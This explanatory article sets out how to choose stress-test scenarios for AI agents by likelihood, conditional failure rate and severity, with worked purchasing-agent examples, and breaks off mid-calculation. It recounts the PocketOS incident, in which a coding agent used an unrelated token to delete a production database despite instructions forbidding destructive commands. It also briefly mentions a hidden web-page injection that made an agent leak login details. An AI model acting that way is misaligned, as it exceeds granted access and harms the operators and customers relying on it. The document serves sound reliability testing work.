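# Choosing stress-test scenarios for AI agents by likelihood and severity

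## What is a stress test of an AI agent, and why must its scenarios be chosen?

A stress test pushes a system beyond its normal working conditions to find out whether and how it fails. Engineers stress-test aircraft wings, and financial supervisors stress-test banks on paper. A stress test of an AI agent does this to software that acts on its own. Testers make a tool fail, feed the agent wrong data, take away a service it relies on or halt a supplier it buys from, and record what the agent does next. There are far more possible disruptions than anyone can test, so someone has to choose which to include, usually by asking how likely each one is and how much harm it could do.

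### Agents, tool calls, disruptions and scenarios

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools and acting on what they return. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents more broadly, as any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them somewhat independently, using tools when a goal requires them. The model interacts with the outside world through tool calls. It writes a structured request, such as a part number and a quantity, and ordinary software executes the request and returns the result as text.

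Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, distinguish agents from chatbots by whether their tool calls can change something or only look things up. An agent given a wrong price may place a wrong order, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, add that orders and transactions can be impossible to undo, and that the agent may have no clear safe state to return to.

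A disruption is an event in the agent's surroundings that departs from normal operation. Many disruptions are small. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses fault injection, which means deliberately making a component fail during a test, to simulate problems such as timeouts, server errors, dropped connections and truncated replies. Other disruptions are as large as a factory fire, and some give no sign that anything is wrong. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed.

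A scenario is a disruption described in enough detail for testers to run it, including what fails, when, for how long and during which task. For example, the price lookup gives no reply for ten minutes, starting just after the agent has compared three suppliers for an order of 500 bearings. "The price lookup fails" is too vague because it leaves out the timing, duration and task.

### A purchasing agent

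An invented example, in which all figures are illustrative, helps to distinguish these terms. A pump manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The agent reads stock levels, compares suppliers on price and delivery time, and places orders. It handles about 10,000 purchasing tasks a year, with about ten tool calls in each. The company has listed eight disruptions that it worries about.

| Disruption | What the agent meets | A bad way to handle it |
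|---|---|---|
| Tool timeout | The ordering tool gives no reply | Sends the order again and buys twice |
| Wrong price returned | A price with the decimal point in the wrong place | Buys several years' supply of a "bargain" |
| Stale stock data | Last week's stock levels, with no warning | Lets a part run out |
| Model provider outage | The underlying AI model goes offline in mid-task | Restarts with no record of the orders it has already placed |
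| Faulty software update | A quantity field that meant single units now means boxes of 100 | Orders a hundred times too much |
| Supplier factory closure | The supplier accepts orders and ships nothing | Keeps reordering from the closed factory |
| Port closure | Delivery dates slip for several suppliers at once | Moves every order to one costly supplier |
| Two at once | The port closes while the stock data are stale | Sees no shortage, so looks for no alternative |

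When the ordering tool times out, the order may never have arrived, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. Retrying is right in the first case but would place a costly duplicate order in the second, so the agent has to check which happened before it retries.

### The PocketOS incident

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for trials. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it searched for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and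 used it to delete the storage volume that held the production data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that nobody had asked for. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of those customers. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered.

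Crane and Railway disagree about some of the blame. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. The two accounts agree on the chain of events, which is awkward for anyone choosing test scenarios. The disruption was a credential mismatch, which is so mild that a designer who ranked scenarios by how alarming they sound would have put it near the bottom. The harm came from how the agent responded and what it could access.

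It also depended on a detail of Railway's software. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since given both routes the same 48 hours, so the same mistake by the same agent would now do much less damage. Crane also quotes Railway's chief executive as replying publicly, "We have evals for this." Evals are tests, and Abdelwahab describes continuous testing of Railway's own agent, but those tests may not have covered a customer's agent using an older route with a token from a stray file.

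The disruption at PocketOS was incidental, and so are all eight in the purchasing example. Estimating the likelihood of a deliberate attack takes different reasoning, because an attacker chooses the moment and the weak point, and repeats whatever worked. Gardhouse and Oueslati mention a case in which someone hid instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page sent its user's login details to an outside server. The number of such attacks last year is a poor guide to next year's because, unlike a timeout, a successful attack encourages more attempts.

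### Likelihood, conditional failure rate and severity

People often combine three separate quantities when they call a disruption "risky". Likelihood is the probability or frequency of the disruption over a stated exposure, such as a year or a tool call. The conditional failure rate is the share of runs in which the agent fails, given that the disruption has occurred. Severity is the size of the harm if the agent fails. At PocketOS, the credential mismatch was an everyday event and the severity was enormous. Nobody has published the conditional failure rate, which is how often that agent would respond to a credential mismatch with a deletion.

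An event's likelihood means little without its exposure, the number of chances it has to occur. At a rate of one timeout per 1,000 tool calls, the purchasing agent will have about 100 timeouts a year if it makes 100,000 calls. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents usually lack this denominator. A report of a deleted database, for example, does not include the number of similar tasks that agents finished without trouble.

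In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reserved "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. The manufacturer can get a frequency for timeouts by counting them in its logs, but it can only have a probability for the closure of a particular factory that has never closed.

The conditional failure rate depends on what counts as failure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and stops or hands over to a person. A plant manager whose production line is stopped while the agent waits for approval might count the same run as a failure, so testers have to define failure before they start. They also have to repeat each scenario because, as Hsu and colleagues explain, the models behind agents can respond differently to the same task. If the agent fails in 6 of 20 runs,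 the estimated failure rate is 30%, with a standard error of about ten percentage points.

Multiplying the three quantities gives the risk as an expected loss:

risk = likelihood × conditional failure rate × severity

Suppose that the factory of a key supplier has a 1% chance of closing in a given year, that the agent mishandles such a closure 30% of the time, and that mishandling costs $1 million. Then the risk is 0.01 × 0.30 × $1,000,000, or $3,000 a year. (The $1 million should include only the loss that better handling would have avoided. A factory closure costs something however well the agent responds.)

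A stress test mainly measures the middle term. The testers cause the disruption themselves, so they could run the factory closure a thousand times and learn nothing about how often factories close. They may learn something about severity if the test environment tracks the consequences. They have to estimate likelihood from other sources, which accounts for much of the difficulty in choosing scenarios.

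The product can also be the same for very different risks. Suppose the agent mishandles 3% of the hundred timeouts a year, at $1,000 each. The expected loss is again $3,000 a year. But the timeouts lead to about three duplicate orders a year, which the accounts department will reverse, while the factory closure carries a 0.3% chance each year of a loss that could put the company out of business. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing.

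Kaplan and Garrick define risk by asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answer is a set of triplets, written {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. For an agent, the probability of the damaging outcome is the product of likelihood and conditional failure rate, here 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. Kaplan and Garrick would keep the whole list, or draw it as a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage, rather than reduce it to one total. The product is still useful for a first ranking, but on its own it is a poor basis for a threshold for deciding whether testers run a scenario at all.

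### Why nobody can test everything

Testers can turn eight disruptions into an unmanageable number of scenarios. Even without "two at once", seven single disruptions remain. Each can occur at any of the ten tool calls in a task and last for one of five durations, from a second to a month. If the agent does 50 kinds of purchasing task, that makes 7 × 10 × 5 × 50 = 17,500 scenarios.

If two different disruptions can occur in the same task, the seven disruptions form 21 pairs. Each disruption in a pair has 50 possible combinations of timing and duration. The total is 21 × 50 × 50 × 50, or 2,625,000 scenarios. With three disruptions in the same task, there are more than 218 million.

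In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) put the price of running one coding agent through a benchmark of 500 programming tasks at $225, or 45 cents a task. If a purchasing task costs the same and every scenario gets 20 runs, testing all the single disruptions would cost about $158,000, all the pairs about $24 million and all the triples nearly $2 billion. With models ten times cheaper, the pairs would be a large but conceivable expense, and the triples would still be out of reach.

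Even these numbers overstate how much a tester can cover, because each entry in the list is a category. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a pipe break in a nuclear plant, which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. "Wrong price returned" likewise covers an error of one cent and an error of a factor of a thousand, and an agent might well catch the larger error and miss the smaller one. Critics of an early American study of reactor safety argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite, while any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point and added a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of, with its own probability. This makes the list logically complete, but "other" does not give a tester a specific scenario to run.

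### What the test is for

Which few scenarios to keep depends on what the testers want to know. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two goals of software testing. In debug testing, testers look for defects so that programmers can remove them. In operational testing, they seek confidence that the software is reliable, so it is essential to draw test cases at random from the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of use occurs. Bank supervisors have another goal, which is to find out whether a bank would withstand a specified shock, such as a deep recession.

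For the purchasing agent, these aims lead to different suites. To estimate performance in ordinary use, the testers would sample from the agent's real workload, with disruptions at their natural rates. A thousand tasks drawn this way would contain about ten timeouts and almost certainly no port closure. To check that the company could withstand a port closure, they would fix that scenario in advance, say three weeks without deliveries, and run it many times against a standard such as "the production line never stops". Likelihood matters here mostly in deciding whether to take the shock seriously. To find unknown weaknesses, they would test the agent wherever they suspect it is fragile, however odd the combination of conditions, and consider likelihood afterwards, when deciding which weaknesses are worth fixing.

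Asgari and colleagues compared fourteen ways of picking a subset of tasks from ten agent benchmarks and found that no single method was best both at estimating the success rate and at exposing failures early. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate. Another method sorts tasks into categories and takes one from each in turn. In one case, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the agent's full score using 100 of the 500 programming tasks, which cut the cost from $225 to $47. For exposing failures, it worked better to have a separate language model judge the difficulty of the tasks in advance. Of the tasks chosen that way, 53.0% revealed a failure, compared with 27.4% under random sampling.

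Those experiments selected among ordinary tasks and injected no disruptions, so they bear on stress tests only by analogy. The main point still seems to apply, since it is almost a matter of arithmetic that a sample chosen for its failures overstates how often the agent fails. Suppose the pump manufacturer's testers assemble the twenty worst combinations they can think of, and the agent fails twelve. The company now has twelve failures to investigate, but it can't conclude that its agent fails 60% of the time. It also still doesn't know whether the agent would handle a port closure, unless one was among the twenty.

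## How do likelihood and severity thresholds select scenarios?

Testers use a threshold on likelihood, severity or a combination of the two to decide whether to run a scenario. They have to apply it before the test, when nobody knows the agent's conditional failure rate. The simplest solution is to assume, for screening only, that the agent will mishandle the disruption every time. The expected loss is then likelihood times severity.

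The purchasing agent could face these three scenarios, whose probabilities and costs are illustrative. Scenario A is a faulty software update, which has a 20% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $50,000. Scenario B is the port closing while the stock data are stale, which has a 0.1% chance and would cost $10 million because production would stop. Scenario C is the key supplier's factory closing, which has a 1% chance and would cost $1 million. Each scenario has an expected loss of $10,000 a year.

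### Four selection rules

The simplest rule sets separate cut-offs for likelihood and severity, and testers run only the scenarios that meet both. With cut-offs of 1% a year and $100,000, the manufacturer rejects A for low severity and B for low likelihood, and tests only the factory closure. High severity can't make up for low likelihood under this rule, so B is rejected even though its severity is a hundred times the cut-off.

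An expected-loss cut-off selects a scenario if its estimated likelihood multiplied by its estimated severity reaches a minimum. If the minimum is $5,000 a year, all three scenarios pass. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence applies here too.

A frequency-consequence line sets a separate minimum likelihood for every severity, and the minimum falls as severity rises. The manufacturer might use this one:

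minimum likelihood = 10% × ($100,000 / severity)^1.5

A scenario costing $50,000 then needs a likelihood of about 28% a year, so A fails. One costing $10 million needs only 0.01%, so B passes easily. The exponent reflects the company's attitude to large losses. With an exponent of 1, the threshold would be an expected loss of $10,000 a year. With 1.5, a tenfold increase in severity divides the required likelihood by about 32, so the company will examine a large loss even when its expected value is small.

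A risk matrix replaces numerical estimates of likelihood and severity with ordinal bands, which are ranked categories such as "low" and "high". Suppose the manufacturer uses five likelihood bands (below 0.2% a year, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%) and five severity bands (below $10,000, $10,000–$100,000, $100,000–$1 million, $1 million–$10 million, and $10 million or more). It numbers the bands in each set from 1 to 5, multiplies each scenario's two band numbers, and tests any scenario that scores 8 or higher.

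| Rule (illustrative setting) | A: 20%, $50,000 | B: 0.1%, $10 million | Factory closure: 1%, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cut-offs (1% and $100,000) | Rejected | Rejected | Tested |
| Expected loss ($5,000 a year) | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Frequency-consequence line (above) | Rejected | Tested | Tested |
| Risk matrix (score of 8) | Tested (4 × 2 = 8) | Rejected (1 × 5 = 5) | Tested (3 × 4 = 12) |

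The four rules produce four different test suites from the same estimates. In particular, the line and the matrix give different results for A and B, though other settings would change the table. If a $10 million loss would close the company, the line fits better. An expected-loss cut-off makes sense for losses small enough to average out over the years.

### Where real thresholds come from

Aviation's best-known safety target is that a catastrophic failure condition, which usually means the loss of the aircraft and several deaths, should occur no more than once per billion flight hours on average. The training firm Sassofia (2024) writes this limit as 1 × 10⁻⁹. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, explains how regulators derived it. Aircraft systems caused about 10% of serious accidents, and the regulators decided that in new designs the systems should cause no more than one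 serious accident per ten million flight hours. Engineers can't check that total until they have analysed every system together, so the regulators "arbitrarily" assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them (10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹). If they had assumed 1,000 conditions, the limit for each would be ten times stricter.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists the one-in-a-billion target among the precedents for measuring agents. The target limits how often a failure may happen, so it would be a mistake to use it as a screening threshold for leaving failures out of the analysis. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024), engineers must assume that any single component can fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and must show that the result would not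 be catastrophic.

The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, also set a required reliability for protective functions such as an automatic shutdown valve. For a function needed no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the average probability of dangerous failure per demand, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 at level 1 and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the range is in dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at level 1 and from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it.

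*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives safety integrity level 4 as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, without a unit. But 10⁻⁵ is the bottom of the level's per-demand band, and its per-hour limit is a thousand times smaller. For the purchasing agent, a safety integrity level could at most describe a safeguard around it, such as a spending limit that blocks oversized orders. The level would not help anyone decide whether to test a port closure.

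American nuclear licensing comes much closer to scenario selection. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry association, wrote a procedure for developers of new reactor types, who cannot rely on the accident lists that regulators built up for conventional reactors. NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019) has developers sort event sequences (an initial fault, the plant's response and the end state) by mean frequency per plant-year.

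| Category | Mean frequency per plant-year |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more |
| Design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Beyond design basis event | 5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 |

Developers then plot each sequence against a frequency-consequence line, with severity measured as the radiation dose at the site boundary. The line passes through 1 rem (a unit of dose) at a frequency of 1 in 100 per year, 25 rem at 1 in 10,000, and 750 rem at 5 in 10 million. Multiplying each pair gives 0.01, 0.0025 and about 0.0004 rem a year, so the line allows less expected dose as accidents get worse. NEI took the points from existing rules. The 1 rem point, for example, matches the federal guideline for protective action in an emergency, because the industry wanted no anticipated event to require such action. A manufacturer could anchor its own line similarly,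 with the largest loss a plant manager may approve at one end and the loss that would breach a bank covenant at the other.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, endorsed a revised version of this procedure but warned against reading its numbers too literally. The NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) treats the line as an aid to judging significance, not as a regulatory limit, and says the lowest frequency, 5 in 10 million, is not a "hard-and-fast cutoff". If the range of uncertainty around an estimate crosses a category boundary, developers evaluate the event in both categories. The factory closure in the example is on the 1% cut-off, and its estimated likelihood might range from 0.3% to 3%, so the manufacturer would test it under the NRC's approach.

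The UK government uses one threshold to decide which risks to assess and a set of bands to compare them. Under an earlier edition of its method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), an accident or natural hazard generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to enter the national assessment. A deliberate attack could instead qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. The threshold appears at one point in that edition as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too low (1 in 100,000 is 0.001%). Such mistakes are easy to make with small probabilities, and whole-number frequencies are safer.

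For each risk that qualifies, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials then place the scenario in one of five likelihood bands, which use the same percentages as the manufacturer's matrix, and give it one of five impact grades, from minor to catastrophic. They assess likelihood over the next five years for accidents and hazards, and over the next two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. They base the impact grade on the most severe of seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and essential services.

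Two features of this method carry over well to agents. First, it grades a scenario by its worst kind of harm, so an agent's order for the wrong chemical is graded by the danger to whoever opens the drum, even if the order is cheap to reverse. Second, officials estimate likelihood and impact for the same specified scenario, which keeps them from pairing the likelihood of a typical event with the damage of an extreme one. For example, a $10 million loss from a port closure should be paired with the likelihood of a closure long enough to cause that loss, not with the likelihood of a one-day closure, which may well happen every year.

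### Converting likelihood to the right exposure

Every threshold above has a unit attached: a flight hour, a demand, a plant-year or a five-year period. Before comparing an estimate with a threshold, testers have to put both on the same exposure. If a fault has probability p at each opportunity and there are n opportunities in a year, then

expected occurrences per year = n × p

chance of at least one in the year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

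A larger company's agent might do 50,000 runs a year with 50 tool calls in each, or 2.5 million calls. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance per call would occur about 2.5 times a year on average, and the chance of at least one occurrence in a year would be about 92%. The pump manufacturer's agent makes only 100,000 calls a year, so it would have the same fault about once in ten years. A vendor that sells the agent to a thousand such manufacturers would see about a hundred occurrences a year among its customers. The vendor and a single customer can therefore apply the same yearly threshold to the same fault and correctly reach opposite decisions.

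The second formula assumes that calls fail independently, but faults in online services tend to come in bursts. An average of 2.5 a year might mean 25 in one afternoon and none for the rest of the decade. The expected count is still right, but the chance of at least one fault in a given year is much lower than 92%. A test that injects one isolated fault will also miss what the agent does when every retry fails.

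The likelihood of meeting some faults depends on how long they go unnoticed as well as how often they occur. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing reveals it when it happens, and measures its exposure time from when an item is known to be working to when it is next known to be working. Stale stock data fit this description. Suppose the stock feed breaks about once every 70 days, and a clerk checks and repairs it weekly. The data will be stale for half a week on average after each break, or about 5% of the time. With a daily check, the figure falls below 1%.

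The choice of period can change how a matrix ranks scenarios. Over one year, scenario A falls in the fourth likelihood band and B in the first, which gives scores of 8 and 5. Over five years, if the yearly risk stays constant, A has a 67% chance of occurring and B about 0.5%. That moves A to the fifth band and B to the second, and both score 10. B now passes a cut-off of 8, although nothing about the company or its suppliers has changed. Anyone who uses the UK bands should therefore also use the UK period, or convert the bands to the period they choose.

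### Splitting one scenario into several

Suppose the manufacturer estimates that a long port closure has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $500,000. This scenario passes all four rules. An analyst then splits it into four scenarios, because a strike, a storm, a grounded ship and a power failure are different events. If each has a likelihood of 0.5%, all four fall below the 1% cut-off. They also fail the other three rules, since each has an expected loss of $2,500, the line requires a likelihood of about 0.9% at that severity, and the matrix score drops from 9 to 6. The company therefore stops testing for a port closure, even though the port is as likely to close as before.

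The analyst may have meant well, since more detail normally improves a risk assessment. But anyone who wants to shorten the test list or avoid an awkward test can produce the same effect deliberately. This is hard to spot in a long register where every row looks reasonable.

NEI handles this by grouping event sequences before screening them. Developers put sequences into families that share a similar initial fault, challenge to the plant's safety functions, plant response, end state and release of radioactive material. They add up the frequencies within each family before assigning the family to a category. In the port example, this brings the four variants back to a total of 2%, so they pass the screen.

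The scenarios in a family need to have more in common than a name. A strike and a storm look almost identical to the agent because both make delivery dates keep slipping. A power failure at the port might also take down the tracking service, so the agent would see no new dates at all. The manufacturer can count the power failure towards the family's likelihood and still test it separately, because testers can run more than one version of a family whose total likelihood justifies testing it. A family as broad as "supply problems" would pass any likelihood cut-off, but testers couldn't tell from it what to run.

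The UK method reaches a similar result by using one generic scenario to represent each type of risk. Officials leave out a risk if its consequences resemble those of a more likely one. This keeps the list short, but it solves the splitting problem only if the representative scenario is assigned the likelihood of the whole group. If a strike represents all port closures but is listed at its own likelihood of 0.5%, the register understates the likelihood of a closure by a factor of four.

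Grouping doesn't help when many unrelated scenarios are each too small to pass the cut-off. The 17,500 single-disruption scenarios counted earlier would add up to $70,000 a year if their expected losses averaged only $4. Nuclear developers therefore check totals as well as individual events. One of NEI's limits requires the total frequency of exceeding a dose of 100 millirem, summed over all the plant's event sequences, to stay at or below once a year. The manufacturer could keep a running sum of the expected losses it has screened out, and lower its cut-off when the sum gets too large.

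### When a matrix ranks risks wrongly

Risk matrices are popular partly because people in a workshop can agree that a scenario is "likely" and "moderate" without producing a number. But the bands hide differences between scenarios in the same band and exaggerate differences between scenarios on either side of a boundary.

Suppose a long outage at the model provider has a 24% chance in a year and would cost $90,000, while a badly wrong price that nobody catches has a 5.5% chance and would cost $110,000. Both fall in the 5–25% likelihood band, but the outage is in the second severity band and scores 4 × 2 = 8, while the wrong price just reaches the third and scores 4 × 3 = 12. The wrong price therefore ranks higher, even though the outage's expected loss of $21,600 a year is more than three times the wrong price's $6,050. Aversion to large losses can't justify this ranking, because the two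 severities are almost the same.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such reversals follow from the structure of matrices, and that they can be systematic when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. In one of Cox's cases, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and every risk lies on the line

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

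A risk is rated "low" if its likelihood and severity are both below 0.5, and "medium" if only one is above 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is therefore low, and the product of the two values is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is medium, but its product is only 0.09. In both examples, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Among all risks with that sum, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one, so choosing the highest-rated risks first would be worse than choosing at random.

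Disruptions to agents often follow this pattern, with timeouts at one end and factory fires at the other. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

Cox also asked when a matrix can be trusted, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the answer for project managers. At a minimum, every risk in the top category should be quantitatively larger than every risk in the bottom one. A top-category cell therefore can't share an edge with a bottom-category cell, because risks just either side of the edge are almost equal, and some in the bottom category will be larger than some in the top. A matrix that sorts scenarios only into "test" and "don't test" must have such an edge, so it can't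 meet this requirement. It needs a middle category, in which testers compare the actual estimates instead of the bands.

Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts most of the published criticism of risk matrices but argues that it doesn't account for how people use them. A matrix gets workshop participants to discuss the same risks on the same scale, and the discussion may be worth more than the rating. Talbot compares Cox's analysis to a laboratory measurement of a drug's lethal dose, which is valid but of little use for understanding how people take the drug. An experienced facilitator would notice that the outage and the wrong price were ranked in a strange order and would move one of them.

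That defence works when a team uses the matrix to start a discussion, but it is much weaker when the team uses the matrix to settle the decision, as when it writes "test everything scoring 8 or more" into its procedures and nobody looks at the scenarios scoring 6. Cox and Talbot both have opinions about how matrices affect decisions, and Cox noted that little research had checked whether they improve them. If the manufacturer already has numbers, it makes sense to rank scenarios by those and keep the matrix as a picture for meetings.

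### Disruptions that arrive together

Scenario B combines a long port closure, which has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, with stale stock data, which occur 5% of the time. Multiplying the two gives its likelihood of 0.1% a year (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001), but this is valid only if they are independent. They may not be, because a storm that closes the port might also cut the warehouse's connection, and staff who are busy finding other routes may skip the weekly check. If the data are stale in half of all long closures, the likelihood is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1% a year. B then passes the likelihood cut-off, and its expected loss rises from $10,000 to $100,000.

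Errors of this kind nearly always lead to underestimating the chance of simultaneous failures, since shared causes are common in software and supply chains. Two suppliers may buy from the same foundry. Two tools that look separate may run in the same data centre, and the agent's fallback model may come from the same company as the model that has just gone down.

The UK method has terms for two kinds of combined risk. Linked risks share a cause, or one causes the other, as when a storm brings floods. Compound risks have separate causes, but one makes the other much worse, as when heavy snow coincides with a fuel shortage. The edition that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published scored only single events and listed the connections next to them, so a planner could see that two risks were linked but not how likely they were to occur together. The UK government now includes 8 linked scenarios in the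 register, alongside 87 standalone risks.

Aviation has a stricter rule. The FAA treats any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure. Engineers must assume that any single failure can happen, so they cannot dismiss such a set by multiplying small probabilities. The manufacturer could likewise assume that a port closure and stale data are related unless someone can explain why they have no common cause. It would then estimate how often the two occur together and use that as the pair's likelihood.

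### A severity level that overrides likelihood

All these remedies improve the estimates or the way testers combine them. Some scenarios are so harmful that an error in the likelihood estimate would be unacceptable. For these, a company can set a severity level and test every scenario at or above it, however low the estimated likelihood and whichever rule it otherwise uses. If the pump manufacturer could not survive a loss of $5 million, it would test every scenario with a loss of at least that much, including B.

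*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* offers a precedent from agent research. It leaves its safety score out of the overall average and treats any decline in safety as a separate constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average well.

An override also protects against sudden jumps in harm. Reactor developers keep event sequences rarer than 5 in 10 million in their analysis to check for what the NRC calls cliff-edge effects, where a small change in one condition dramatically changes how the plant behaves. Supply chains can have the same problem. If the manufacturer has twelve days of bearings in its warehouse, a ten-day port closure barely affects it, but a fourteen-day closure stops the production line. A designer who tested only the ten-day closure, because it was likelier, would wrongly conclude that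 the company was safe.

If severity strictly overrides likelihood, the test list has no limit, because people can always imagine a worse scenario. The list would have to include a meteorite hitting the warehouse and every supplier going bankrupt in the same week. The FAA keeps its version of the override manageable by applying it only to single failures and to failures that might share a cause. A company testing an agent could do the same, and add a more elaborate combination only when someone can describe a believable way for it to happen. That standard still requires a judgement about likelihood, though a coarser one than a percentage, and is close to what financial supervisors call "severe but plausible".

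## How can a scenario be both severe and plausible?

Making a scenario harsher usually makes it less likely, so testers who want it to be both severe and plausible have to decide where to stop. Mokinski (2017), in *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, defines a scenario as severe if testers would expect it to do harm, and plausible if it has a "non-negligible" probability of happening. These definitions don't specify how small a probability has to be to count as negligible. Supervisors mostly leave that threshold to judgement, while statisticians have tried to calculate it.

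### What supervisors leave to judgement

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, wrote in 2018 that stress scenarios should be severe and varied enough to test a bank's resilience meaningfully, given the objective of the exercise. It summed this up as "sufficiently severe but plausible". The Committee did not set a minimum probability or loss. A single threshold for all banks would make little sense, because a fall in house prices that would ruin a small mortgage lender might do little harm to a global bank.

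The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, applies the phrase "severe but plausible" to operational failures, such as the loss of a data centre. Under its supervisory statement SS1/21, a firm identifies its important business services and sets an impact tolerance for each, the most disruption it could accept, usually expressed as a length of time. The firm then tests whether it could stay within that limit during severe but plausible disruptions, which it chooses itself.

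The pump manufacturer could do the same with its purchasing agent. Suppose the company decides to tolerate a production stoppage of two days at most. That defines a bad result more precisely than "supply problems" does. But the company still has to decide whether a three-week port closure is plausible, and the manager who would have to pay for extra stock has a reason to say it isn't.

In the Bank of England's own exercises, the Bank picks the scenario, so a firm can't choose an easy one. The Bank's standards still rest on judgement, and they change with experience. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee revised its impact tolerance for payments and settlement after a 2022 test in which firms modelled damaged data in a retail payments system.

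### Plausibility as a distance

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, turned the Basel Committee's words into a calculation. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a joint distribution to the risk factors, meaning the quantities that drive the loss. The distribution describes how much each factor varies and how the factors move together.
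2. Draw a boundary around the combinations of factors that are plausible under that distribution.
3. Search inside the boundary for the combination with the largest loss.

The boundary is set by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination is. For a single factor, it is just the number of standard deviations from the average. For several factors, it also takes account of correlation, so a combination that goes against the usual pattern is further away than one that follows it. If s is the scenario, μ the average and Σ the covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances), then

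d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Suppose the manufacturer's losses depend on two factors. One is the delay in deliveries through the port, x, and the other is the price of substitute parts, y. Both are measured in standard deviations above their averages, so each has a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.5, because buyers bid up substitutes when deliveries are late. The loss is 2x + y, in units of $100,000. (All these figures are illustrative.) The distance then simplifies to

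d² = (x² − xy + y²) / 0.75

The company treats every point within a distance of 3 as plausible. Participants in a workshop might set both factors to three standard deviations, which gives the point (3, 3) and a loss of 9. This point has a distance of 3.46, so it lies outside the plausible region even though each value is plausible alone. Long delays combined with unusually cheap substitutes, (3, −3), would be much less plausible, with a distance of 6.

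When the loss is a simple weighted sum like this one, the search needs no computer. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the loss weights (2, 1) gives the direction in which losses grow fastest for each unit of distance:

(1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1) = (2.5, 2)

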